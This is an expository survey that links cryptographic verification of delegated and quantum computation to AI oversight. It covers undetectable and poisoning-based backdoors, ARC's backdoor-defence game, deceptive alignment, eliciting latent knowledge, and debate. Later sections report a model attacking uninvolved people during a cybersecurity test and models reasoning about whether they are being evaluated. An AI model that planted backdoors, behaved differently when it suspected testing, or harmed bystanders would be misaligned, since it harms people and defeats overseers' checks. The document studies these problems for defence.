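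Suppose the worker in the garbled-circuit scheme knows that the true answer to some run is 1. It can compute, under encryption, a response that contains the correct output key if the first bit of that key is 1, and gibberish if it is 0. The worker cannot read its own response, but it learns the bit from whether the client accepts. After 128 runs like this, one for each bit, the worker knows the whole output key for 1. The next time the true answer is 0, it can encrypt that key and send it, and the client will accept the wrong answer.

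There are several ways to deal with this:

- **Hide the verdict.** The original scheme assumes that the worker never learns of a rejection. This is hard to ensure in practice, since a client who rejects an answer will often complain or refuse to pay.
- **Stop after one bad response.** Choi, Katz and colleagues, in *Multi-Client Non-Interactive Verifiable Computation*, suggest this. It also cuts off an honest worker after a single transmission error.
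- **Replace the secret.** With garbled circuits, the client has to repeat the whole preparation. Chung and colleagues let the client delegate most of the preparation too, using four messages and another layer of encryption. In one version, the client and worker prepare spare keys in the background, which works if errors are not too frequent.
- **Use a different kind of secret key.** Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein (2011), in *Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs*, keep a designated verifier but avoid the problem. They need a new assumption, roughly that anyone who can produce certain related numbers must know the exponent that links them.
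- **Keep no lasting secret.** If the client picks new secrets for every input, a rejection reveals nothing useful about the next one.

### Letting anyone check

Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan, in *How to Delegate and Verify in Public*, took the last approach. They use attribute-based encryption, in which a key made for a function F opens a ciphertext labelled x only if F(x) = 1. The worker gets one key for F and another for its opposite, which is 1 whenever F is 0. To delegate an input x:

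1. The client picks two random messages and encrypts both with the label x, one for each of the worker's keys.
2. It publishes the output of a one-way function on each message.
3. The worker can open only one of the ciphertexts. It returns the message inside, which shows whether F(x) is 1 or 0.
4. Anyone can apply the one-way function to this message and compare the result with the published values.

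Parno and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sets up a computationally demanding data analysis once. Lab assistants then send patients' data to a cloud service, and patients can check their own results. The patients have to trust the doctor's set-up and the lab assistant, who knows both messages and could give the worker the wrong one.

| Scheme | Client's preparation | Main assumptions | Do visible rejections help a cheat? | Who can check |
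|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gennaro and colleagues | At least as long as one run | Fully homomorphic encryption, and garbled circuits that stay secure when inputs are chosen later | Yes | The client |
| Chung and colleagues, with delegated preparation | Short, but takes four messages | Fully homomorphic encryption | Yes, unless the client replaces its key | The client |
| Parno and colleagues | At least as long as one run | Attribute-based encryption | No | Anyone |
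| Short proofs made with the Fiat–Shamir method | Choosing a hash function | The hash behaves like a random oracle | No | Anyone |

Attribute-based encryption was faster than fully homomorphic encryption, but when Parno and colleagues wrote, it covered only formulas built from AND, OR and NOT. A year later, *Pinocchio* (Parno, Howell and colleagues, 2013) presented a system for general programs. Setting it up takes work proportional to running the program once.

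With a secret-key scheme, the client cannot convince a third party that an answer is right, because the client knows every output key and could have written the worker's response itself. Publishing the secret key afterwards would let outsiders repeat the check, but they would not know whether the worker had received the key earlier. In a dispute over payment, the client can falsely claim that a correct answer failed the check, and the worker can prove otherwise only if checking is public.

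### Checking a quantum computer

An ordinary computer cannot feasibly repeat a large quantum computation. Some results are still easy to check, such as the factors found by Shor's algorithm, but many have no known short proof that an ordinary computer could check. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether an ordinary computer could check every efficient quantum computation. Early protocols required the verifier to have a small quantum device or to use two quantum provers that could not communicate with each other. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) described a protocol that required only an ordinary computer and a single quantum prover.

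The protocol first turns the claim into a large set of constraints on qubits. If the claim is true, some quantum state violates very few of them, and an honest prover can prepare that state. The verifier can estimate the violations if it can choose which of two measurements, called standard and Hadamard, is made on each qubit. Both give 0 or 1, but they measure different properties, and making one measurement destroys the information the other would have revealed.

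The verifier has to rely on the prover's equipment for these measurements. A prover who knew in advance which measurement the verifier wanted could make up results to fit. So for each qubit, the verifier sends a pair of functions, f₀ and f₁, which hide its choice:

- For a Hadamard measurement, the two functions have the same outputs. Each output y comes from one input to f₀, called x₀, and one input to f₁, called x₁. Without the trapdoor, nobody can feasibly find both.
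- For a standard measurement, the two functions have no outputs in common, so each y comes from only one function and one input. The trapdoor shows which.

The prover cannot tell which pair it has, assuming that learning with errors is hard. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The prover applies f₀ where its qubit is 0 and f₁ where it is 1, using a quantum combination of all possible inputs. It measures the output and sends the result, y, as a commitment.
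2. The verifier tosses a coin and announces either a test round or a measurement round.
3. In a test round, the prover sends a bit b and an input x. The verifier checks that f_b(x) = y.
4. In a measurement round, the prover makes Hadamard measurements of the qubit and of the stored input. It sends the resulting bit and a string d.

The trapdoor lets the verifier interpret a measurement round. If the verifier chose a standard measurement, it ignores what the prover sent in step 4 and finds which function y came from. If y came from f₁, the result is 1.

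If the verifier wanted a Hadamard measurement, it uses the trapdoor to find both inputs. Suppose they are x₀ = 101 and x₁ = 011, whose XOR is 110. If the prover sent d = 010, the inner product of 010 and 110 is 1, so the verifier flips the prover's bit. If the inner product were 0, the verifier would leave the bit alone. The inner product acts like a hard-core bit. The prover cannot predict it without knowing both inputs, so it cannot control the result.

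In each round, the verifier either tests the prover, which reveals nothing about the computation, or asks for a measurement, which gives a result without checking it. The prover must commit to y before it learns which kind of round it is. Mahadev proved that if a prover always passes the tests, no efficient observer can tell its measurement results from measurements of a real quantum state. If the prover fails 1% of the tests, the results may deviate by about 10%, the square root of 1%. The verifier therefore repeats the exchange many times, as *Succinct Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* (2022) explains.

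The hardness assumption only has to hold while the prover and verifier are interacting, because a prover who later learns to solve learning with errors cannot change what the verifier has already accepted.

### Results from 2026

Mahadev's protocol requires a lot of computation from the prover. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Holler and Natarajan, 2026) reports that this computation grows with the cube of the number of gates, so a circuit ten times larger requires about a thousand times more. This growth occurs because the fraction of violated constraints differs less between right and wrong computations as the circuit gets larger, so the verifier needs more measurements to tell them apart. The protocol still improved greatly on a two-prover protocol from 2013, whose computation grew at least as fast as the 8,192nd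 power of the number of gates.

Holler and Natarajan avoid the constraints by having the verifier get the prover to prepare qubits in random states from a list of ten, without the prover learning which ones. The verifier can then mix test rounds with rounds that run the real circuit, and the prover cannot tell them apart. The total resources needed grow only slightly faster than the size of the circuit, though the number of messages grows with the number of steps the circuit must do in sequence.

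Mahadev's protocol takes four messages. Ideally, the verifier would publish a key once and the prover would send a single message for each claim. Barhoush, Morimae and colleagues (2026) showed in *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* that no black-box proof can base the security of such a scheme for QMA on standard assumptions like learning with errors, even if the verifier keeps a secret key. QMA is a quantum version of NP in which the witness is a quantum state. Their result depends on an unproved assumption, roughly that ordinary strings cannot replace some quantum witnesses. It doesn't cover ordinary quantum computations, where the prover needs no witness. One-message schemes do exist in the random oracle model.

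Nobody knows how a classical verifier could check every efficient quantum computation by a single prover without a hardness assumption. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2026) gives a protocol that needs no such assumption for one artificial problem that uses an oracle.

Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues (2026) also use planted tasks in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation*. Their client sends a server a stream of quantum circuits, each of which outputs one bit. Some are tests that output a secret bit chosen by the client. The others run the real computation and then flip or keep its answer, depending on another secret bit. The client obfuscates every circuit, which makes two circuits indistinguishable if they have the same size and behave the same way. Every circuit in the stream behaves either like one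 that outputs 0 or like one that outputs 1, in equal proportions, so the server cannot pick out the tests. The client accepts if the server gets every test right and the real circuits all give the same answer once the client undoes the flips.

With a one-way function, Gheorghiu and colleagues can also make the check public. But nobody has yet built this kind of obfuscation for quantum circuits from standard assumptions. Other researchers have tried simpler ways of scrambling circuits to hide a planted answer, but later work usually recovered the answer efficiently on an ordinary computer.

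## Looking for hidden behaviour in a trained model

A client who delegates the training of an AI model needs it to work on inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but a dishonest trainer may have added a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model give a chosen answer.

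Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier. As with Dual EC, only the holder of a secret key can use it. The holder can get whichever decision they want by slightly changing a loan application, for example in the last digits of the amount. Without the key, no efficient test of the model's behaviour finds the backdoor. Even someone who can query both the original model and the altered one cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ.

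That theorem applies to examiners who see only the model's answers. For examiners who also see the weights, the same researchers proved a narrower result about two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a different kind of backdoor can be hidden just as well in a restricted class of deep networks. Neither result covers an ordinary large language model, so an examiner who studies its weights might still find a backdoor.

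### Checking the training and adding noise

The bank could ask for a proof that the trainer ran an agreed program on agreed data, using random numbers the bank supplied. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only if the bank knows how to train the model and just needs someone else's computers. Alam and Saalmann add in their MIT lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML* (2026), that the proof doesn't protect against harmful training data.

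The bank can also run each application through the model several times with random noise added, and take the most common decision. This can disrupt a backdoor that depends on a small, precise change, but the bank has to know roughly how large the change is. An attacker who expects the noise can use larger changes, or corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input. Training the model a little further might also break the backdoor, but some backdoors survive this.

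### The backdoor-defence game

An examiner who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. That would be enough for a bank that checks each application before acting on the model's decision. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, studied this problem as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024):

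1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function from an agreed class, such as decision trees of a certain size.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the normal function on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
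4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets the normal function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which case it is.

The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, and each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of them and 0 on the rest. If the attacker knew that the trigger was 417 before choosing either function, they could choose a normal function that outputs 1 on 417 and a backdoored one that outputs 1 on 802. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, together with a second, unrelated random input, so they could do no better than guess.

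Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose the normal function first. Suppose it outputs 1 on input 300. If the trigger is then 417, the backdoored function must output 1 there, since the normal one outputs 0. The defender can flag any input on which the function outputs 1, and will be right 99.9% of the time.

### When the defender can win

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The VC dimension in the example above is 1, because no function in that class outputs 1 on two different inputs.

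A class with VC dimension 100 has 100 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker can restrict the inputs to those 100, pick a random pattern, and flip the answer on the trigger. This changes 1% of the inputs, and the other 99 answers don't reveal what the flipped answer was before. So the defender has no chance if ε, the share of inputs the attacker may change, is 1% or more. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

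The defender can win by running the given function on some random inputs, learning a new function from the results, and checking whether the two agree on the suspicious input. The backdoored function rarely differs from the normal one, so a small enough sample probably contains no altered answers, and the new function will resemble the normal one. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

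For example, suppose ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. The defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs, and each sample has at most a one in five chance of containing an altered answer. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but if the class has an efficient learning algorithm, one that quickly finds a nearly correct function from random examples, the defender can use that instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

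Sometimes there is a faster defence that involves no learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If the trigger reached a leaf within 30 questions in both the normal tree and the backdoored one, the trees would disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those questions. That would be at least 2⁻⁶⁰ of all inputs, which is already the limit set by ε. Apart from borderline cases, the trigger therefore has to reach a leaf more than 30 questions deep in one of the trees. Fewer than one in a million random inputs go that deep in the normal tree, so the defender can count the questions and flag any input that needs more than 30.

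Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it looks at how the function arrives at its answer.

They also proved that, for general circuits of polynomial size, an efficient defender facing the best attacker can do only negligibly better than tossing a coin. The proof assumes one-way functions and the kind of obfuscation that Gheorghiu and colleagues use to hide their test circuits. Researchers have constructed this obfuscation for ordinary, non-quantum circuits from well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe its use in neural networks as far from practical.

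### Getting help from an untrusted AI

A defender can do better with a powerful assistant, even an untrustworthy one. *safe distillation with a powerful untrusted ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a user who has a trusted but slow source of answers, such as a human expert, and asks a powerful AI to build a fast copy of it (distillation). The user can consult the expert during testing but not afterwards, and the AI might build a copy that is wrong on a single catastrophic input.

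The post describes a method that works for every class of polynomial-size circuits:

1. The user gets the expert's answers to many random questions.
2. The AI proves how many functions in the class fit all those answers. Nearly all of these functions agree with the expert on nearly every question.
3. Each time a new question arrives, the AI has to prove that more than 99% of these functions give the same answer as the copy. If it cannot, the user flags the question.

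Suppose 1,000 functions fit. If the copy is right, at least 990 of them agree with it on most questions. If the copy is wrong on the catastrophic question, probably at most 10 agree with it there. The AI can use Goldwasser and Sipser's protocol to prove that a set is large, but it has little chance of convincing a checker that a set of 10 functions contains 990.

This does not contradict ARC's result about circuits, because ARC's defender has neither an expert to consult nor an assistant with unlimited computing power. The post also describes the method's weaknesses. The method assumes that the catastrophic question is random, whereas a hostile AI would want to choose it. The AI has to supply a proof for every question, even after the copy is in use. It also has to do enormous computations, since the class could contain 2⁴⁰⁰ functions for inputs of 20 bits.

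### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Sometimes a user can correct a model's answers without knowing whether it has a backdoor. The user runs the model on random inputs related to the one of interest, but not on that input itself, and works out the answer from the outputs.

Suppose the right answer for an input (x, y) is 3x + 5y + 2 modulo 17. A model gives the right answer on all but 3 of the 289 possible inputs. One of the exceptions is (4, 6), where the right answer is 10 but the attacker has made the model output 1. To find the right answer, the user picks a random step, such as (7, 2), and adds it to (4, 6) once and then again, which gives (11, 8) and (1, 10). Because the function is linear, its values at the three points are equally spaced, so the value at (4, 6) is twice the value at (11, 8) minus the value at (1, 10).

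| Random step | Model's answer after one step | Model's answer after two steps | Estimate for (4, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) | 7 | 4 | 2 × 7 − 4 = 10 |
| (5, 1) | 13 | 16 | 2 × 13 − 16 = 10 |
| (2, 3) | 14 | 5 (wrong) | 2 × 14 − 5 = 23 ≡ 6 |

The third estimate is wrong because the second new point happened to be another bad input. Each new point is uniformly random on its own, so an estimate is wrong at most about 2% of the time, whichever inputs the attacker corrupted. If the user makes 11 estimates and takes the most common one, the chance of a wrong result is less than one in ten million.

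*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to inputs that are lists of real numbers. Each query must look like a typical input. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of every line from the centre to the surface lies within half the radius, but that inner region contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume. Points spread evenly along the line would fall near the centre far too often, so the method has to favour points near the surface.

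This magnifies small errors. Suppose the input of interest is at the centre and the two queries are at distances 0.97 and 0.99 from it. If each of the model's answers is off by 0.01, extending the line back to the centre can give an error of 0.98. In general, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. The user takes the median of many estimates, so a few wildly wrong answers do no harm.

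The method covers three kinds of problem:

- **Linear functions.** The number of queries does not depend on the number of dimensions, and the user needs no new training data. If the noise in the real data is not malicious, a refined version that uses some data reduces the growth in errors slightly.
- **Polynomials of low degree.** The user queries more points on each line and fits a curve through them. Errors grow much faster as the degree increases.
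- **Functions built from a limited number of strong patterns,** each of which is the XOR of some of the input bits. These include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. Goldreich and Levin's method for finding a hidden input from predictions of its hard-core bit can also find these patterns. The user then measures each pattern's strength on fresh data and builds an entirely new model.

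The user has to assume that the real-world relationship is close to one of these types, but does not have to trust the model, because they can check its average accuracy on a few fresh examples. Here the attacker may choose which input to corrupt, while nature chooses the distribution of inputs. In ARC's game, the attacker chooses the distribution and nature chooses the input.

Nobody knows whether anything similar works for language. It would have to turn a question into random, typical-looking questions whose answers determine the original answer. Alam and Saalmann list this as an open problem.

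Both ARC's defence and this one operate after an input arrives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that for some tasks, defending at that stage can stop attackers who would beat any fixed, published model. They studied misleading inputs, however, not backdoors.

### Backdoors planted through training data

Many practical attacks install a backdoor by mislabelling training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this method cannot produce a backdoor that is easy to install but infeasible to reconstruct. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

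Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. Neither did better than chance when recognising the trigger required solving a problem related to learning with errors.

The defender needs examples of the trigger, which might come from an earlier incident or from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The proof does not show how to find the first example. It also does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers used in training, so it is consistent with the 2022 theorems.

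### Hidden behaviour from ordinary training

ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can act against its developers' wishes later. The normal function stands for a cooperative model, the backdoored function for a deceptive one, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC acknowledges that its results are useful only to the extent that the analogy holds.

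The theorems about undetectable backdoors concern someone who deliberately hides a backdoor and keeps the key. Ordinary training involves no such person, though it can still produce hidden behaviour or private knowledge. The theorems therefore give little reason to expect that such behaviour would be impossible to find. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in their proof about circuits, but find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

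The defences do not carry over automatically either. ARC's defender benefits from a random trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger need not be random. The model might misbehave only when it sees signs that training is over. Defences based on learning might also produce another deceptive model if their training process is similar to the one that produced the first. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers training a new model to imitate a suspect one, in the hope of copying its abilities without its misalignment. It rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising, but says their effectiveness is hard to judge.

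Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. A method that could identify how a model detects that it is no longer in training would not depend on the trigger being random. So far they have few examples beyond decision trees.

Developers who train their own models also have information that a bank buying one would lack, including the training data and a full record of the training process. Christiano and colleagues note that anyone with the secret key used to build their obfuscated backdoor could easily detect it. They suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the function was made.

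## Judging an AI system that knows more than its overseer

A model with no hidden behaviour can still be hard to judge, because it may know more than its overseer, the person or weaker system that has to assess its output. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the term scalable oversight for the problem of rewarding intended behaviour even when people cannot efficiently judge it. A trapdoor looks like a good model of this situation, since its holder can easily do something that others can't. But most features of a trapdoor have no clear counterpart in an AI system:

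| | Trapdoor | What an AI system knows |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Short, often a few thousand bits | Possibly spread across billions of weights |
| Origin | Someone generates it on purpose | Training produces it, and usually nobody plants it |
| Use | The holder can use it whenever they like | The system may use it in one setting and not in another |
| Transfer | The holder can copy it to anyone | The system may be unable to report it |
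| What stops other people | A hardness assumption | Perhaps only a lack of time or expertise |

Learning one of the two 1,024-bit primes behind a 2,048-bit RSA key is enough to do everything the key's owner can. But an overseer who copies a language model's weights understands no more than before, and now has a second system to judge.

A model may also fail to act on something it can state. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

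An overseer can gain more from extra effort than a codebreaker can. Someone without the private key can't read RSA messages by working harder, unless the hardness assumption is wrong, but an overseer who has to review 10,000 lines of code may only need a hundred hours or a colleague who knows the programming language. Developers can also inspect the AI system's weights. No general method is known for finding knowledge in an ordinarily trained model, but nobody has proved that doing so is infeasible.

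The trapdoor analogy fits best when someone plants a backdoor. Vaikuntanathan, in *Cryptography and AI*, gives the example of a network with a built-in signature checker. If the input contains a valid signature, the network outputs whatever the attacker wants. Like a cryptographic trapdoor, the attacker's signing key is short, deliberately generated and easy to share. But even here the AI system doesn't hold the secret, because it contains only the public key.

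### Answers that come with a witness

An overseer can easily check a far more capable system if the system can provide a short witness. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), with a version in Lean. Lean checks every step mechanically, so readers can be sure of the result without following the argument.

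The same month, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, completed the formalization in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are treated as natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. A mismatch of this kind let Trail of Bits forge Google's proof. However, reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the proof.

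Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues have tried to train models to supply their own evidence, in work that Vaikuntanathan lists under the name "self-proving models". Their main example is the greatest common divisor. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. As evidence it can add

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. To verify that 18 is the greatest common divisor, the verifier only has to confirm this calculation and check that 18 divides both numbers.

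The researchers trained a small language model that gave the right answer about 99% of the time. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it could prove only about 60% of its answers. Rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted a proof raised this to about 78%. Training on examples that also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation let it prove about 96%. A badly trained model may fail to prove a right answer, but it can't prove a wrong one, because soundness depends only on the verifier.

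### When human judgement is the only standard

No program can check which of two research projects is more worthwhile. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could at least predict which one experienced researchers would prefer:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions.
2. Ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
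3. The authors kept pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues reported 77% agreement for the final 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the preferred choice 60% of the time. That is only just better than chance, since tossing a coin for each pair would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. No other model did better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance and one below it.

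Some of the models' mistakes plainly did not come from superior insight. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

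The human scores have limits too. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *TASTE*, calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The published schedule supports this, allowing 150 minutes for 15 proposals. A more basic problem is that the test measures agreement with the researchers, so a model would lose marks for noticing a flaw that all ten of them had missed.

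Running the experiments and checking the results can partly avoid this problem. Kanke (2026) did this in *rTaste* and found only limited evidence that models can pick the best experiments in advance. Six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments, and a separate program tried to run them all. The models' top choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they beat choosing the experiment the model had written down first. AI models judged which experiments were valuable, so that part was still a matter of opinion.

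A model's approval may be very weak evidence that a proposal is sound. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, approved all the proposals that experts considered sound but rejected only 5.4% of the weak ones. If half of all proposals are weak, about 49% of the ones it approves are weak too. With a harsher prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the weak proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones.

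### Eliciting latent knowledge

Training a model to match human judgement may teach it to repeat human mistakes, even when it knows the right answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its owners want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using what the system knows.

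The owners can label only cases that they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One is an honest reporter, which translates what the system knows into plain language. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the video shows it | Yes | Yes |
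| A thief takes it, and the video shows an empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | No | Yes |

Training data that leaves out cases like the photograph does not favour the honest reporter. If the owners include such a case but label it "yes" because the video fooled them, training favours the human simulator.

The owners could use more careful labellers, perhaps with AI assistants, but the reporter might then learn to simulate a more careful person, who is harder to fool but still makes mistakes. They could also favour simpler reporters. This works if honest translation is simple, but the system might represent the world so differently from people that imitating a person is simpler. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but none solved the problem in the worst case.

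The worst case may not arise in practice. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then tried to recover the correct answers by applying a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the models' internal values. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in a standard measure of accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors themselves and already knew the right answers.

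It is hard to tell whether a probe has found knowledge or something else when the answers aren't known. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues examined a method that looks for a pattern in a model's internal values without using labels. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the text, the method detected which word they had added rather than whether the statement was true.

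Another objection is that a model may not have definite beliefs to report. Baig and colleagues note that detecting deception requires attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is difficult. Christiano, Cotra and Xu limit the problem to straightforward questions, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. A system that can protect the diamond presumably tracks its location. The objection is stronger for questions like which research project is best, because the model may have no settled answer.

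Owners could also wait and check the vault. That works when they can observe the outcome and undo any harm, but an overseer often has to decide before knowing the outcome.

### Debates about a hidden text

An overseer can have two AI systems argue instead of training one to be honest. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about long stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two AI debaters could read the story, and each defended one answer over three rounds. The judge saw only the debate. Software marked any quotation that matched the story exactly, so debaters could not invent evidence unnoticed.

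Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges did worse with a single AI adviser that was assigned the wrong answer half the time than they did with a debate. Selecting more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than it helped the opponent.

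In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models to judge stronger ones. Some questions were about a text hidden from the judge. In other tasks, which covered mathematics, coding, logic and interpreting images, the judge could see the whole problem. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on the hidden-text questions but gave mixed results on the other tasks.

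A hidden text resembles a trapdoor more closely than superior skill does, because the experimenter withholds it on purpose and the debaters could show it to the judge, who would understand it. If the question is whether the captain survived, the sentence "They buried the captain at dawn" may settle it. The quotation is a short witness, and software can check that it matches the text by comparing characters. If one debater quotes misleadingly, the other can quote the next line.

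Suppose two grandmasters disagree about a chess move in front of a beginner. The beginner can already see the whole board, so the grandmasters have no hidden information to quote. They can explain their reasons, but the beginner may not be able to tell which explanation is better. High accuracy in the hidden-text experiments therefore doesn't show that debate would work here. Debate could also fail when an argument contains an error that neither side can find.

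Later studies leave this question open. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about stories hidden from the judges, and found that this training made the judges more accurate. Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested debate on contested factual claims, such as those about COVID-19. People judged these claims about ten percentage points more accurately after a debate than with a single adviser.

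In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled an overseer rated 400 Elo points below the system it oversees, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about 91% of the points. They estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in their debate game, but only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to catch a backdoor in code.

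### Secrets the overseer keeps

An overseer can also keep information from the AI system, such as which tasks are tests. This works only if the system can't tell tests from real work, as with planted tasks in delegated computation. Chung and colleagues' scheme uses encryption to make the two look alike. A language model normally receives its tasks unencrypted, so evaluators have to make the tests realistic.

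*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that in AISI's tests of models before release, many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour were weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

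A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, or acting on the possibility. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure, counting transcripts in which a judge connected signs of test awareness inside the model to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

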